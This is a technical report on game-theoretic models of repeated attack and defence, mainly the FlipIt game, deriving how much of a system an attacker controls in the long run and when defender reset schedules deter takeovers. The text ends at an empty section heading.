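# When can defenders keep part of a system uncompromised? Equilibria of repeated attack and defence with costly takeovers

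## What does it mean for a system to be partly compromised in the long run?

Security researchers often model the struggle over a computer system as a game between an attacker, who takes over parts of the system, and a defender, who takes them back. Neither wins permanently. The attacker finds a new way in after a clean-up, the defender cleans up again, and each move takes money or effort. The models predict how much of the system the attacker holds on average in the long run. Many build on the takeover game in *FLIPIT* by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2012), who advise designers to expect repeated total compromise, including the theft of cryptographic keys. On that assumption, it is more useful to ask how much of a system stays clean, and for how long, than whether the system is secure.

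An employee at a company with ten servers opens an infected attachment, and an attacker gets control of one server. Days later, an administrator wipes the server and reinstalls its software, and the attacker starts looking for another way in. Each server is a *part*, a unit that is either clean or compromised at any moment, and the reinstallation is a *reset*. A password or cryptographic key can also be a part, and replacing it is its reset.

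Treating a server as either wholly clean or wholly compromised is a simplification, since real intruders often start with limited access and widen it. Zheng, Lu and Xu (2016) make the same simplification in *Preventive and Reactive Cyber Defense Dynamics Is Globally Stable*, where they count a computer as compromised from the first penetration until somebody cleans it.

### The compromise fraction

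The compromise fraction, written ρ (rho), is the long-run average share of parts under the attacker's control. For a single part, it is the share of time the attacker controls that part. Ten servers have 3,650 server-days in a year, so if the attacker controls 1,825 of those server-days, ρ is 0.5. Zheng and colleagues count compromised computers as a share of the network, while van Dijk and colleagues measure the share of time for which a player controls one resource. For a fleet, averaging over both servers and days combines the two measures.

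Systems with the same average can differ in ways that matter a great deal in practice. With ten servers, a ρ of 0.5 could mean that the attacker permanently owns five and never touches the other five, or that all ten keep changing hands and each spends half its time compromised. An administrator who knows which five servers are always clean can safely move the payroll there, but if all ten keep changing hands, no server is safe for it.

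Some systems work correctly as long as not too many of their parts are compromised at once. Suppose the company runs a system of ten servers that tolerates five compromised ones. If five servers are permanently lost and the other five are never compromised, the system never fails. If each server is instead compromised half the time, independently of the others, ρ is the same, but six or more servers are compromised at once about 38% of the time (own calculation, from the binomial distribution).

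ρ also leaves out harm that outlasts the attacker's control. In *Game Strategies in Network Security*, Lye and Wing (2002) analysed attacks on a small network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. Their administrator can delete a password-stealing program and close the account the attacker used, but no action restores the network to its earlier state once the attacker has copied the important data. If the ten servers are compromised in turn, the attacker may have copied secrets from all of them by the end of the first year, even if ρ is only 0.1.

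### Costs of moving and the value of control

The contest depends on four quantities. Two are payments for a single action, and the other two accumulate for as long as a part stays compromised. The dollar figures here are made-up examples for the ten-server company.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover cost | kA | what the attacker pays for each takeover | $400 for a phishing campaign |
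| Reset cost | kD | what the defender pays for each reset | $200 in labour and lost service |
| Reward rate | r | what the attacker gains per day from one compromised server | $50 |
| Loss rate | c | what the defender loses per day from one compromised server | $300 |

The attacker's reward rate can differ from the defender's loss rate. An attacker who rents out a stolen server's computing power may earn far less than the company loses. *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats* (2017) estimates the loss rate by adding up the cost per unit of time of each vulnerability on each machine, weighted by how likely the attacker is to exploit it.

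Lye and Wing usually set the attacker's reward equal to the minutes of work that an attack causes the administrator (ten minutes, for instance, to remove a compromised account and restart the web service), but the two figures differ for some events. This makes the game general-sum. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains. *FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022) uses the zero-sum form for a contest over a physical control system, so every dollar the attacker spends on a takeover counts as a dollar gained by the defender. This makes the mathematics easier but fits our company poorly, because the company doesn't receive the money a criminal spends on phishing.

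Dividing a cost by the matching daily rate gives a break-even time. The attacker needs kA/r = 400/50 = 8 days of control to recover the cost of a takeover. The defender recovers the cost of a reset if it prevents kD/c = 200/300 = 2/3 of a day of compromise. The cost ratio κ (kappa) is the defender's break-even time divided by the attacker's, here about 0.08. A low κ means that, relative to what each side has at stake, a reset costs the defender much less than a takeover costs the attacker.

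Keeping a server may also cost the attacker something. Van Dijk and colleagues describe long-running intrusions in which human operators watch over the attack to keep it hidden, and operators need paying. Their game has no such charge, however: a player's score is the share of time in control minus the cost of moves. So the following is an own derivation. Let h be the holding cost per day. A takeover that gives the attacker T days of control earns

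profit = (r − h)T − kA.

If h is larger than r, the attacker loses money for every T, even if the takeover is free. An attacker with no server therefore does best not to take one over, and one who already has a server does best to abandon it. With r = $50 and h = $60, the attacker loses $10 for each further day of control. If h is only $10, the attacker can still profit, but the break-even time rises from 8 days to 10.

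This argument works only if the reward arrives as a steady flow. An attacker who wants one file can copy it on the first day and leave, so a high holding cost does little to protect the company.

### The two-state model

The simplest way to get a number for ρ is to follow one server day by day. Let a be the probability that a clean server falls during a day, and d the probability that the defender restores a compromised one. Both stay fixed for now. If p is the probability that the server is compromised today, then tomorrow it is

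p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)a.

The first term covers a server that was compromised and stayed so, and the second a clean one that fell. In the long run p stops changing, which happens when the flow into compromise equals the flow out of it: (1 − ρ)a = ρd. Solving for ρ gives

ρ = a/(a + d).

With a = 0.2 and d = 0.1, ρ = 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, so between six and seven of the ten servers are compromised on an average day. Average durations give the same figure. A clean spell lasts 1/a = 5 days and a compromised spell 1/d = 10 days, so a server is compromised for 10 days out of every 15. The starting point hardly matters, because the gap to the long-run value shrinks by 30% a day. From a clean start, the probability of compromise is 0.20, 0.34 and 0.44 over the first three days and reaches 0.65 by the tenth.

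This formula is also a special case of one published by Zheng and colleagues, who study computers that can infect their neighbours. For a computer with no neighbours, their equilibrium condition reduces to a/(a + d) (own calculation). They also prove that their network always settles at the same long-run level of compromise, wherever it starts. A defender can therefore estimate that level by inspecting a sample of machines, without knowing the underlying probabilities. They checked the result only by simulation because they had no access to real attack data.

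As long as a is above zero, ρ reaches 1 only when d = 0, that is, when the defender never restores anything. Any effort at all keeps the long-run share below full. This is less comforting than it sounds, since with a = 0.2 and d = 0.01 the attacker still holds 95% of the server-days. At the other end, ρ falls to zero only if a = 0. (If both are zero, each server stays in whatever condition it started.)

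The model also limits what the attacker can achieve against a given defender. Even if the attacker retakes every server the day after its reset, so that a = 1, ρ reaches only 1/(1 + d), which is 0.91 for d = 0.1. This limit comes from the assumption that each reset keeps a server clean for at least one day. If the attacker can retake a server within minutes, the model needs a time step of minutes too, with new values for a and d.

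### Why the probabilities need game theory

So far a and d have been fixed numbers, like the failure rate of a light bulb. In a real contest people choose them, and each side's best choice depends on what the other is doing.

In the long run, takeovers and resets happen equally often, at a rate of ad/(a + d) per server per day. In the company example (own calculation, with no holding cost), a = 0.2 and d = 0.1 give an average of one takeover per server every 15 days. The attacker earns about $33 a day per server from control and spends about $27 on takeovers, a profit of nearly $7. Raising a to 1 would lift the profit to about $9. The 0.67 computed above is therefore a poor prediction, even though it is correct for a = 0.2, because an attacker with these costs would not stay at that rate.

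A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The pair a = 0.2, d = 0.1 is not an equilibrium, because the attacker gains by speeding up. To predict ρ, we find an equilibrium and put its values of a and d into the formula.

The Nash test treats the other player's strategy as fixed. But sometimes the defender can move first and let the attacker see its strategy. Suppose the company programs its servers so that each has a one-in-five chance of being reinstalled every day, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A takeover then lasts five days on average and earns the attacker $250 but costs $400, so the attacker stays away. The programme costs the company $40 per server per day.

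This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. With no attacker, the company could save the $40 by switching the programme off, and an attacker who expected that would come back. The outcome lasts only if the company has committed itself to keeping the programme running. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker picks the best response. The defender chooses the commitment that leaves it best off given that response. (One in five may not be the best commitment, as a slower programme could be enough.) Van Dijk and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which the attacker learns the defender's rate of play before the game begins.

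The right concept depends on whether the attacker can observe the defender's policy and has reason to believe it will last. An automatic reinstallation schedule is easier to believe than a promise to be vigilant.

### Why this is not a repeated game

In the contest between attacker and defender, moves in one round can change the game played in the next, so it is not a repeated game in the strict sense. In a strictly repeated game, such as rock-paper-scissors played many times, the players face an identical game each round. They may remember earlier rounds and respond to them, but their past moves do not change the game itself.

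A server that the attacker took on Monday is still compromised on Tuesday unless somebody resets it, and it goes on earning r and costing c without any further move. This makes the contest a stochastic game, a type of model that Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). The game is always in some *state*, here the list of which servers are compromised, so ten servers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Choices both produce today's rewards and set the odds for tomorrow's state, as *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) explains. A repeated game is the special case with only one state.

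Lye and Wing's network illustrates how much the state can matter. Starting from normal operation, their attacker can expect to cause damage worth about 210 minutes of recovery work. Once a password-stealing program is running on the web server, the same attacker, with the same skills and options, can expect to cause about 716 minutes' worth. The exact values deserve little weight because Lye and Wing chose the transition probabilities by intuition.

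Game theorists call a strategy in such a game stationary if it depends only on the current state. For a single server, stationary strategies give the two-state model again. If attempts always succeed, a is the probability that the attacker moves when the server is clean, and d is the probability that the defender resets it when it is compromised. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) credits Fink with proving in 1964 that an equilibrium in stationary strategies always exists if there are finitely many players, states and actions and the players give future rewards less weight than present ones. There may be more than one such equilibrium, as Lye and Wing point out, and different equilibria can imply different values of ρ.

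In Banik and Bopardikar's game, the players' equilibrium choices determine the compromise fraction. At each step, both players decide whether to pay for a move. If only one moves, that player has control afterwards. If both move, the moves cancel and control stays where it was. Let kA and kD be the attacker's and defender's costs of moving, and let V be the difference that control at the next step makes to the value of the game. If control is worth more than either cost, both players randomise, because a defender who was sure the attacker would stay idle would not pay to move, and an attacker who was sure the defender would stay idle would move. While the defender has control, the attacker moves with probability kD/V and the defender is idle with probability kA/V. Control changes hands only when both happen, which has probability kA·kD/V². While the attacker has control, the defender moves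 with probability kA/V and the attacker is idle with probability kD/V, so control changes hands with the same probability.

In terms of the two-state model, a equals d. If V stays constant over time, ρ is therefore one half, whatever the two costs are (own derivation). Cheaper resets change how often control switches, but not the share of time each side has it. This result depends on the rule about simultaneous moves, under which whoever has control can pay to guard it. It would not apply to the company's servers if reinstalling wiped the machine no matter what the attacker did that day.

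## How much compromise does the simplest takeover game predict?

In Banik and Bopardikar's game, both players can see who has control. In practice, a company may find out that an intruder has stolen a password only months later, or never. FlipIt, by van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest, models this kind of hidden contest over a single resource. Either player can take the resource at any moment by making a costly move, and a player learns who holds it only by moving. If both players move at regular intervals, the game has an exact solution, in which ρ depends only on the costs.

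### The rules of FlipIt

Three of the four authors worked at RSA Laboratories, part of the security company RSA. *FlipThem*, a later paper on contests over several resources, points out that RSA was the victim of a targeted attack in 2011. The intruders were reportedly after the secrets of organisations that used RSA's login tokens. Van Dijk and colleagues name this breach and the Stuxnet worm, which disabled an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, as examples of advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for long intrusions run by human operators. They drop cryptographers' usual assumption that a secret key stays secret or, at worst, leaks only in part.

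In the paper's illustration of the rules, each player has a panel with one button and one light. Pressing the button costs a fixed amount and always gives control to whoever pressed it. The light flashes if the press changes who has control. If it doesn't flash, the player already had control and wasted the press. If both players press at exactly the same moment, the presses cancel. Neither player can see the other's panel. The score, as before, is the share of time in control minus the cost of moves.

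At our ten-server company, the defender's move is to reinstall a server. This is a blind reset, because the administrator doesn't know beforehand whether anything is wrong. The attacker's move is to launch a new phishing campaign. The same game can describe a whole company, where the attacker's move is a thorough breach and the defender's is a clean-up of every machine. Van Dijk and colleagues also apply it to cloud storage, where the "attacker" is a provider that quietly moves files to cheaper disks, and the defender is a customer whose audit forces the provider to put them back.

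A player who learns nothing during the game can only follow a timetable fixed in advance, possibly with random gaps between moves. The timetable is *periodic* if all gaps have the same length. It is a *renewal* strategy if the player draws each gap independently from one fixed probability distribution. An *adaptive* player learns something with each move, such as when the opponent last moved, and uses this to time its next move.

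### From two timetables to a compromise fraction

Suppose the defender resets a server α times a day and the attacker takes it over β times a day, both at regular intervals. Each player has a random phase, meaning that it picks the time of its first move at random within its first interval. Without this randomness, an opponent who knew the timetable could always move just afterwards and hold the server almost all the time.

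Say the defender resets every 16 days and the attacker strikes every 32. Half of the 16-day intervals then contain a takeover. It is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so on average it gives the attacker 8 days of control before the next reset. The attacker holds the server for 8 days in every second interval, or a quarter of the time. In general, an interval of length 1/α contains a takeover with probability β/α, and the attacker then holds the server for half the interval on average. If the attacker is the faster player, the same argument gives the defender's share. So

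ρ = β/(2α) if α ≥ β,

ρ = 1 − α/(2β) if α < β.

These are averages over the random phases, and a single contest can go very differently. If both players move every 16 days and the attacker's moves fall one day after the resets, the attacker holds the server for 15 days out of every 16, forever. Van Dijk and colleagues remedy this by having a player draw a new random phase at its 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th moves, and so on. The redraws become rarer, but they are frequent enough for the actual share to settle at the average.

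### Each side's best timetable

Let tA be the cost of a takeover and tD the cost of a reset, both measured in days of control. For the company, tA is 8 days and tD is 2/3 of a day, the break-even times from before. The attacker's score is ρ − tA·β and the defender's is 1 − ρ − tD·α.

Take the attacker first, with α fixed. As long as it moves no faster than the defender, its score is

β/(2α) − tA·β = β(1/(2α) − tA).

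This is a straight line in β. If the bracket is positive, the attacker should speed up, at least until it is as fast as the defender. If the bracket is negative, it should not attack at all. Once the attacker is faster than the defender, its score is 1 − α/(2β) − tA·β. The slope with respect to β is α/(2β²) − tA, and setting that to zero gives β = √(α/(2tA)). The attacker's best response is therefore

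- β = √(α/(2tA)), faster than the defender, if α < 1/(2tA);
- any β between 0 and α, all with a score of zero, if α = 1/(2tA);
- no attack, if α > 1/(2tA).

The defender's best response is the mirror image, with tD in place of tA and the rates exchanged.

In equilibrium, each player's timetable must be a best response to the other's. The players cannot each be faster than the other, and neither can drop out. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would stop resetting the server, and the attacker would then want to attack. If the defender never reset the server, one takeover would last forever, so a single reset would be well worth making. In the remaining equilibria, at least one player is indifferent between several rates.

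Suppose tD is smaller than tA. If α = 1/(2tA), the attacker is content with any rate up to α. The defender chooses that α only if it is the best response to β, which requires √(β/(2tD)) = 1/(2tA). Solving for β gives

α = 1/(2tA), β = tD/(2tA²), ρ = β/(2α) = tD/(2tA).

If tD is larger than tA, the same steps with the roles exchanged give

β = 1/(2tD), α = tA/(2tD²), ρ = 1 − tA/(2tD).

With equal costs, both players move at the rate 1/(2tA) and each holds the server half the time.

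Van Dijk and colleagues prove these rates. In their example, a reset costs 1 and a takeover costs 1.5. The defender moves at rate 1/3 and the attacker at rate 2/9. The attacker has control a third of the time, and the defender scores 1/3 while the attacker scores 0. The formulas above give the same numbers.

### When control is worth more to one side

In the original game a day of control is worth the same to both players, but the company loses $300 a day from a compromised server while the attacker gains only $50. This changes little. The attacker's profit per day is rρ − kA·β. Dividing it by r doesn't affect which β is best, and it turns the profit into ρ − (kA/r)β, which is the attacker's score in FlipIt with tA = kA/r. In the same way, the defender's cost becomes tD = kD/c. The cost ratio κ is tD/tA, so

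ρ = κ/2 if κ ≤ 1,

ρ = 1 − 1/(2κ) if κ ≥ 1.

*Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) normalises the costs in the same way for a cloud service that sends steering commands to driverless vehicles. Putting its equilibrium rates into its formula for the attacker's share gives the two lines above (own calculation).

For the company, κ is 1/12, so ρ is 1/24, or about 4%, compared with 67% under the fixed probabilities in the previous section. If the attacker also pays a holding cost of $10 a day, its reward rate falls to $40, κ to 1/15 and ρ to about 3%.

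The next table keeps the company's figures for the takeover cost ($400), the reward rate ($50) and the loss rate ($300), and changes only the cost of a reset. A reset can cost thousands of dollars if the server runs a production line that has to stop. The defender's net payoff is the value of the clean time minus spending on resets, so zero means the defender does no better than if it had lost the server for good. All entries were calculated for this report.

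| Reset cost | κ | Days between resets | Days between takeovers | ρ | Attacker's net payoff per day | Defender's net payoff per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1/12 | 16 | 192 | 0.04 | $0 | $275 |
| $1,200 | 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 0.25 | $0 | $150 |
| $4,800 | 2 | 64 | 32 | 0.75 | $25 | $0 |
| $24,000 | 10 | 1,600 | 160 | 0.95 | $45 | $0 |

With κ = 0.5, the attacker earns $12.50 a day from control and spends the same amount on takeovers. The defender keeps the server clean three-quarters of the time, which is worth $225 a day, and spends $75 a day on resets. With κ = 2, the defender's clean time is worth only $75 a day, and the resets also cost $75. The attacker earns $37.50 a day and spends $12.50. With κ = 10, the defender resets the server about once every four and a half years, and the attacker controls it 95% of the time.

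### Why the side with the higher relative cost breaks even

When the attacker moves less often than the defender, each takeover gives it control for half a reset interval on average. This average doesn't depend on how often it attacks, because no two of its takeovers fall between the same two resets. If the average were longer than the attacker's break-even time, it would attack more often until it was no longer the slower player, and if it were shorter, it would stop attacking. The attacker can therefore be the slower player in equilibrium only if half a reset interval equals its break-even time. This is why the defender in the first two rows resets every 16 days, twice the attacker's break-even time of 8 days.

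When κ is above 1, each reset gives the defender half a takeover interval of clean time on average. Given the attacker's schedule, that clean time is worth exactly the cost of the reset.

Oddly, each player's costs determine how often the other acts. When the reset cost falls from $1,200 to $200, the defender still resets every 16 days, but the attacker slows down from one takeover every 32 days to one every 192. The attacker must slow down for the game to stay in equilibrium, because if takeovers stayed as frequent, the cheaper resets would lead the defender to reset more often than every 16 days.

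I would put less trust in the exact value of ρ, because an attacker who breaks even has no reason of its own to choose 192 days. While the defender resets every 16 days, the attacker earns nothing whether it never attacks or attacks every 16 days, so ρ could be anything from 0 to 0.5 (own derivation). The prediction of 4% depends entirely on the defender's incentives. If the attacker struck more often than the equilibrium rate, the defender would respond by resetting more often, and the attacker would start to lose money. This response takes time and requires the defender to notice that takeovers have become more frequent.

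The same weakness matters more when κ is above 1. There the defender is indifferent between its equilibrium timetable and giving up on the server. If it gave up, ρ would go to 1 and the defender would be no worse off, as long as the attacker kept to its old timetable. In the model, the defender returns because the attacker would stop launching takeovers of an uncontested server, so a reset would again keep the server clean for a long time. A real company that had given up on a server might not check it again.

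### Cheaper takeovers and no detection

Under the formula, ρ stays below 1 for every finite κ, even though the defender never detects anything. The defender resets the server on a timetable, whether or not it is compromised. When κ is below 1, a reset finds a compromised server with probability β/α, which equals κ. In the company's case, eleven resets out of twelve wipe a clean server (own calculation). The resets are still worthwhile because the remaining one ends a takeover that could otherwise have lasted indefinitely.

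The protection becomes weak as takeovers get cheaper. Suppose the company's resets still cost $200 but the attacker finds cheaper ways in. The results are own calculations from the formula:

| Takeover cost | κ | ρ | Days between resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 16 |
| $100 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 4 |
| $33 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| $10 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 4.4 |
| $1 | 33 | 0.985 | 44 |

As takeovers get cheaper, the defender at first resets more often. Below about $33 per takeover, it resets less often as the cost falls, because a reset no longer keeps the system clean for long enough. As the cost approaches zero, the defender's reset rate does too, and ρ tends to 1. At every takeover cost below $33, the attacker strikes once every 1.3 days, twice the defender's break-even time. It doesn't need to attack constantly, because the threat of a quick return is enough to make resets not worthwhile.

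ρ also never reaches zero while resets cost anything, unless the defender can commit to a timetable, which is the subject of the next section.

All these calculations hold the reward and loss rates fixed, but insiders, for example, can change them. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an employee who can steal or leak part of what the defender controls. When the insider does nothing, the equilibrium rates are those of the periodic game. If the insider leaks a fixed share g of the value of every clean day, control is worth only 1 − g times as much to the defender, and κ rises to κ/(1 − g) (own derivation). With κ = 0.5 and a leak of 20%, ρ rises from 0.25 to 0.31. Compromise increases even though the attacker's costs and rewards are unchanged, because the defender has less to protect. In the full game the insider decides how much to leak, so g would depend on the incentives.

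The value of control can also depend on ρ. In the worked example in *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick and colleagues), the vehicle follows risky commands from the cloud, meaning those far from what its own controls would do, only while compromise is rare. Once compromise is common enough, the vehicle would ignore them, so whoever controls the cloud sends low-risk commands instead. These are worth less both to an attacker who wants to cause a crash and to the honest operator, and ρ depends on the ratio of the two values. *iSTRICT* (Pawlick, Chen and Zhu, 2018) extends the idea to many cloud services and finds that such selective trust caps the probability of compromise, whatever attacks and defences cost. The plain game has no such cap, since ρ approaches 1 as the cost of a takeover falls to zero. So a defender who can't raise that cost may still be able to make control less useful to the attacker.

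### Irregular timetables

In the equilibrium above, each player's timetable is the best reply among periodic timetables only. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that irregular gaps would not help a player whose opponent uses a periodic or renewal strategy, because the periodic strategy scores highest among all renewal strategies with the same average rate. (Their proof excludes irregular timetables whose gaps are all multiples of some fixed unit, such as whole days.) The periodic equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium when players can also choose renewal strategies. The result also holds if a player learns the opponent's average rate before the game begins.

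The reason is that irregular resets leave some long gaps. Suppose the defender still resets every 16 days on average, but with a reset equally likely at every moment (the exponential strategy). A randomly chosen moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so the average time since the last reset is 16 days, compared with 8 for a regular timetable. Against an attacker who strikes every 32 days, random resets raise ρ from 0.25 to 0.43 for the same spending on resets (own calculation from the paper's formula).

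It is still worth asking how much of the result depends on regular timetables, since real attackers and administrators rarely keep to one. Suppose both players move at completely random times and choose only their average rates. The compromise fraction is then β/(α + β), the two-state formula from the previous section with rates in place of daily probabilities. Solving the two first-order conditions gives β/α = κ, and so

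ρ = κ/(1 + κ) (own derivation).

For κ = 0.5, 2 and 10 this comes to 0.33, 0.67 and 0.91, compared with 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95 for regular timetables. Compromise still stays below full at every finite κ and approaches full as takeovers become free. But the weaker side no longer just breaks even. With κ = 0.5, the attacker makes about $5.60 a day, because extra takeovers bring diminishing returns from the start and the early ones earn more than they cost. I would therefore rely on the general relation between κ and ρ more than on the prediction that the weaker side earns exactly nothing. Random timing by both players is an equilibrium only if neither can keep to a regular timetable, since by the paper's result either would gain by switching to one.

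Much less is known outside renewal strategies. Van Dijk and colleagues leave open which timetables are best when both players can use any fixed timetable, including one whose gaps depend on earlier ones. In *Extending the analysis of the FlipIt game* (2013), a master's thesis supervised by Rivest, Rossides tries one more type of defender timetable, called "biperiodic", against attackers with and without feedback.

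The periodic solution also depends on both players being equally unable to see who controls the server. In the paper's own counterexample, an attacker who has stolen a password can check whether it still works by trying to log in, while a company that changes the password doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen it. The ability to check matters most when κ is large. With κ = 10, nine out of ten of the attacker's takeovers in the equilibrium are of a server it already controls (own calculation), and checking first would save the money spent on them. An attacker who can see when resets happen does even better against a regular timetable, by attacking right after each one.

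The paper describes the game in which both players adapt as the most challenging case, and asks whether they might end up cooperating. Both could gain by slowing down together, because the share of control depends only on the ratio of their rates. If both players in the κ = 0.5 row moved half as often, ρ would stay at 0.25, the attacker would make $6.25 a day instead of nothing, and the defender's net payoff would rise from $150 to $187.50 (own calculation). With fixed timetables this truce would not last, because the attacker would profit from speeding up again. Players who can see and punish a breach might be able to keep it. An attacker and a company that have never communicated would have to reach such a truce by trial and error, so it is hard to say whether it would ever happen.

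Later papers fill some of the gaps. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) models an attacker who sees everything the defender does, with strict limits on both players' resources. In that model, a periodic defence and an attack whose timing is random and independent from one move to the next are best responses to each other, even when the players could choose adaptive strategies. So regular resets can remain a sensible choice in a richer game, but the result doesn't carry over to FlipIt with unlimited moves. *QFlip* (2019) uses a learning program to study adaptive play.

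### Resets that fail and takeovers that take time

In FlipIt, every move succeeds immediately. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a version in which moves succeed only with some probability, but do not solve it. If takeover attempts succeed with probability s and κ is at most 1, the attacker makes at most one attempt between two resets, so each attempt gains on average s times as much as in FlipIt at the same cost. This is equivalent to a takeover that always succeeds but costs kA/s, so ρ becomes sκ/2 (own derivation). With κ = 0.5 and half of all attempts failing, ρ falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the defender can reset every 32 days instead of every 16.

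Failed resets do more damage. If resets come every 16 days and always work, a takeover lasts 8 days on average. If each works only half the time, the attacker keeps the server for one extra interval on average, so a takeover lasts 24 days (own calculation). One realistic cause of failure, mentioned in the paper, is that patching a server may remove an intruder who used a published vulnerability but not one who used a vulnerability unknown to the defender. Only a full reinstallation removes both. A company that counts patches as resets could badly underestimate ρ.

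Assuming that takeovers are instant, on the other hand, makes the model too pessimistic for the defender. Suppose the attacker needs three days to get in and a reset during that time ruins the attempt. With resets every 16 days, an attack started at a random moment then gives 5.3 days of control on average, compared with 8 for an instant takeover (own calculation). That is worth about $264 to the attacker, less than the $400 the attack costs, so the reset schedule that lets an instant attacker break even would deter this slower one.

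## When can the defender make attacking not worth the cost?

In the equilibrium of the periodic game, the company resets each server every 16 days, and the attacker still holds each one about 4% of the time. The attacker makes no profit, so a slightly faster schedule would turn every attack into a loss. Like the random reinstallation programme in the first section, such a schedule lasts only if the company commits to it. Commitment can often bring ρ down to zero, and how often the company must reset the servers to achieve this depends mainly on whether the attacker can see the resets.

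### When the attacker cannot see the resets

Suppose the company resets a server α times a day at regular intervals, and the attacker knows this rate but not the dates. As in the periodic game, a takeover lasts half a reset interval on average, so it earns r/(2α). Every rate of attack loses money if this is less than kA, that is, if

α > r/(2kA).

Van Dijk and colleagues derive this threshold with the reward rate set to 1. For the company, it is 50/800 resets a day, or one every 16 days. If the company resets every 15 days, a takeover earns the attacker $375 on average and costs $400, so the attacker stays away and ρ is zero. The resets cost $13.33 a day per server, which leaves the company $286.67 of the $300 that a clean day is worth, compared with $275 in equilibrium.

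Committing to a reset schedule helps the defender most when resets are expensive. At $3,600 per reset, κ is 1.5, and in equilibrium the attacker holds the server two-thirds of the time and the company nets nothing. If the company committed to a reset every 16 days, it would spend $225 a day on resets, keep the server clean and net $75 a day (own calculation).

The defender sometimes does better by announcing a slow schedule and tolerating attacks than by deterring them. Van Dijk and colleagues compare the two options for an attacker who learns the defender's rate before the game. Deterrence leaves the defender 1 − κ/2 of a clean server's value, and the best slow schedule leaves it 1/(8κ). Deterrence is better for the defender up to a κ of about 1.87. Above that, the slow schedule is better, and ρ jumps from 0 to 0.87 (own calculation from their rates).

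The deterrent schedule also leaves little room for error. If the company resets every 17 days instead of every 15, the attacker's best response is to strike about every 16.5 days, and ρ rises from 0 to 0.51. The attacker makes only $1.50 a day, but the company loses $154 a day to compromise (own calculation). At exactly 16 days, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker does whatever is best for the defender.

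*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds this fragility in simulations of random games where the defender protects one of five targets and the attacker sees only a limited number of the defender's choices. The exact Stackelberg commitment performs badly on average because it usually lies on the boundary between two attacker responses. Commitments that keep some distance from the boundary come close to the best possible payoff. Resetting every 12 days instead of every 15 would cost the company $3.33 more a day, but it would also deter attackers whose takeovers cost as little as $300.

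A margin also helps against attackers who calculate badly. With resets every 15 days, an attacker loses only $25 per attack on average, and a careless one may not notice. If it attacked every 30 days, it would hold the server a quarter of the time (own calculation). *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies attackers who are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. Even when such an attacker is nearly rational, the defender's best commitment may not resemble the best one against a perfectly rational attacker.

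### When the attacker sees each reset

An attacker who reads a company's email through a stolen password notices at once when the password stops working. Suppose it can also retake the account immediately. It then holds the account for the whole interval between two resets instead of half of it, so a takeover earns r/α. To deter this attacker, the company needs

α > r/kA,

which is twice the earlier rate. For the company that means a reset every 8 days, at $25 a day. Van Dijk and colleagues find the same threshold for an attacker who learns the dates of a regular timetable. Below it, the attacker moves right after each reset and the defender has control for almost no time at all.

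The outcome is therefore all or nothing (own derivation). A regular schedule that fails to deter the attacker buys no clean time, so the defender either deters the attack or gives up. Deterrence costs kD·r/kA a day and saves c a day, so it is worth buying if κ is below 1. Hence

ρ = 0 if κ < 1,

ρ = 1 if κ > 1.

Random resets don't change this, as long as the attacker sees each one when it happens. An attacker who holds off after a reset gives up control in the meantime. Its only reason to wait is to avoid paying for a takeover that another reset would soon undo, so on average it won't give up more than the kA/r days of control that a takeover costs. Each reset thus buys at most kA/r days of clean time, while its cost to the defender is equivalent to kD/c days. If the server is clean for a share 1 − ρ of the time, the defender's net payoff, as a share of the value of a clean server, is at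 most

(1 − ρ)(1 − κ).

With κ below 1, this is largest at ρ = 0. With κ above 1, every schedule loses money.

The table compares the periodic equilibrium with the two kinds of commitment. The dollar figures are the company's net payoff per server per day, and the deterrent schedules have no safety margin. All entries are this report's own calculations.

| Reset cost | κ | Equilibrium, resets hidden | Commitment, resets hidden | Commitment, resets seen |
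|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.08 | ρ = 0.04, $275 | ρ = 0, $287.50 | ρ = 0, $275 |
| $1,200 | 0.5 | ρ = 0.25, $150 | ρ = 0, $225 | ρ = 0, $150 |
| $3,600 | 1.5 | ρ = 0.67, $0 | ρ = 0, $75 | ρ = 1, $0 |
| $4,800 | 2 | ρ = 0.75, $0 | ρ = 0.88, $19 | ρ = 1, $0 |
| $24,000 | 10 | ρ = 0.95, $0 | ρ = 0.98, $4 | ρ = 1, $0 |

When κ is 2, commitment with hidden resets makes the defender better off but raises ρ. The company resets every 256 days instead of every 64, and the attacker, who needs to return less often, attacks every 64 days instead of every 32. The company loses some clean time, but its savings on resets outweigh that loss. A defender who cares only about money will therefore sometimes accept a higher ρ.

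The all-or-nothing result requires an attacker who watches continuously. In the version that van Dijk and colleagues analyse, the attacker learns when the last reset happened only when it makes a costly takeover. One such observation is enough to predict every later reset if the defender follows a regular timetable, but it is useless if resets are completely random, because the time since the last reset then doesn't help predict the next one.

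The defender can then gain something even without deterring the attacker. The best random schedule deters the attacker only if κ is below about 0.85. For κ = 2, it resets the server every 254 days on average, and the attacker strikes every 70 days. The attacker holds the server 87% of the time, and the company nets about $19 a day instead of nothing (own calculation from their formulas).

The defender can do better by waiting a fixed time after each reset before the random part begins. In the paper's simulations, this raised the defender's payoff by between 15% and 140%. With κ = 0.5, the payoff rose from 0.50 to 0.72 of the value of a clean server, and the attacker still did not attack.

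### Slow takeovers and attackers who do not respond

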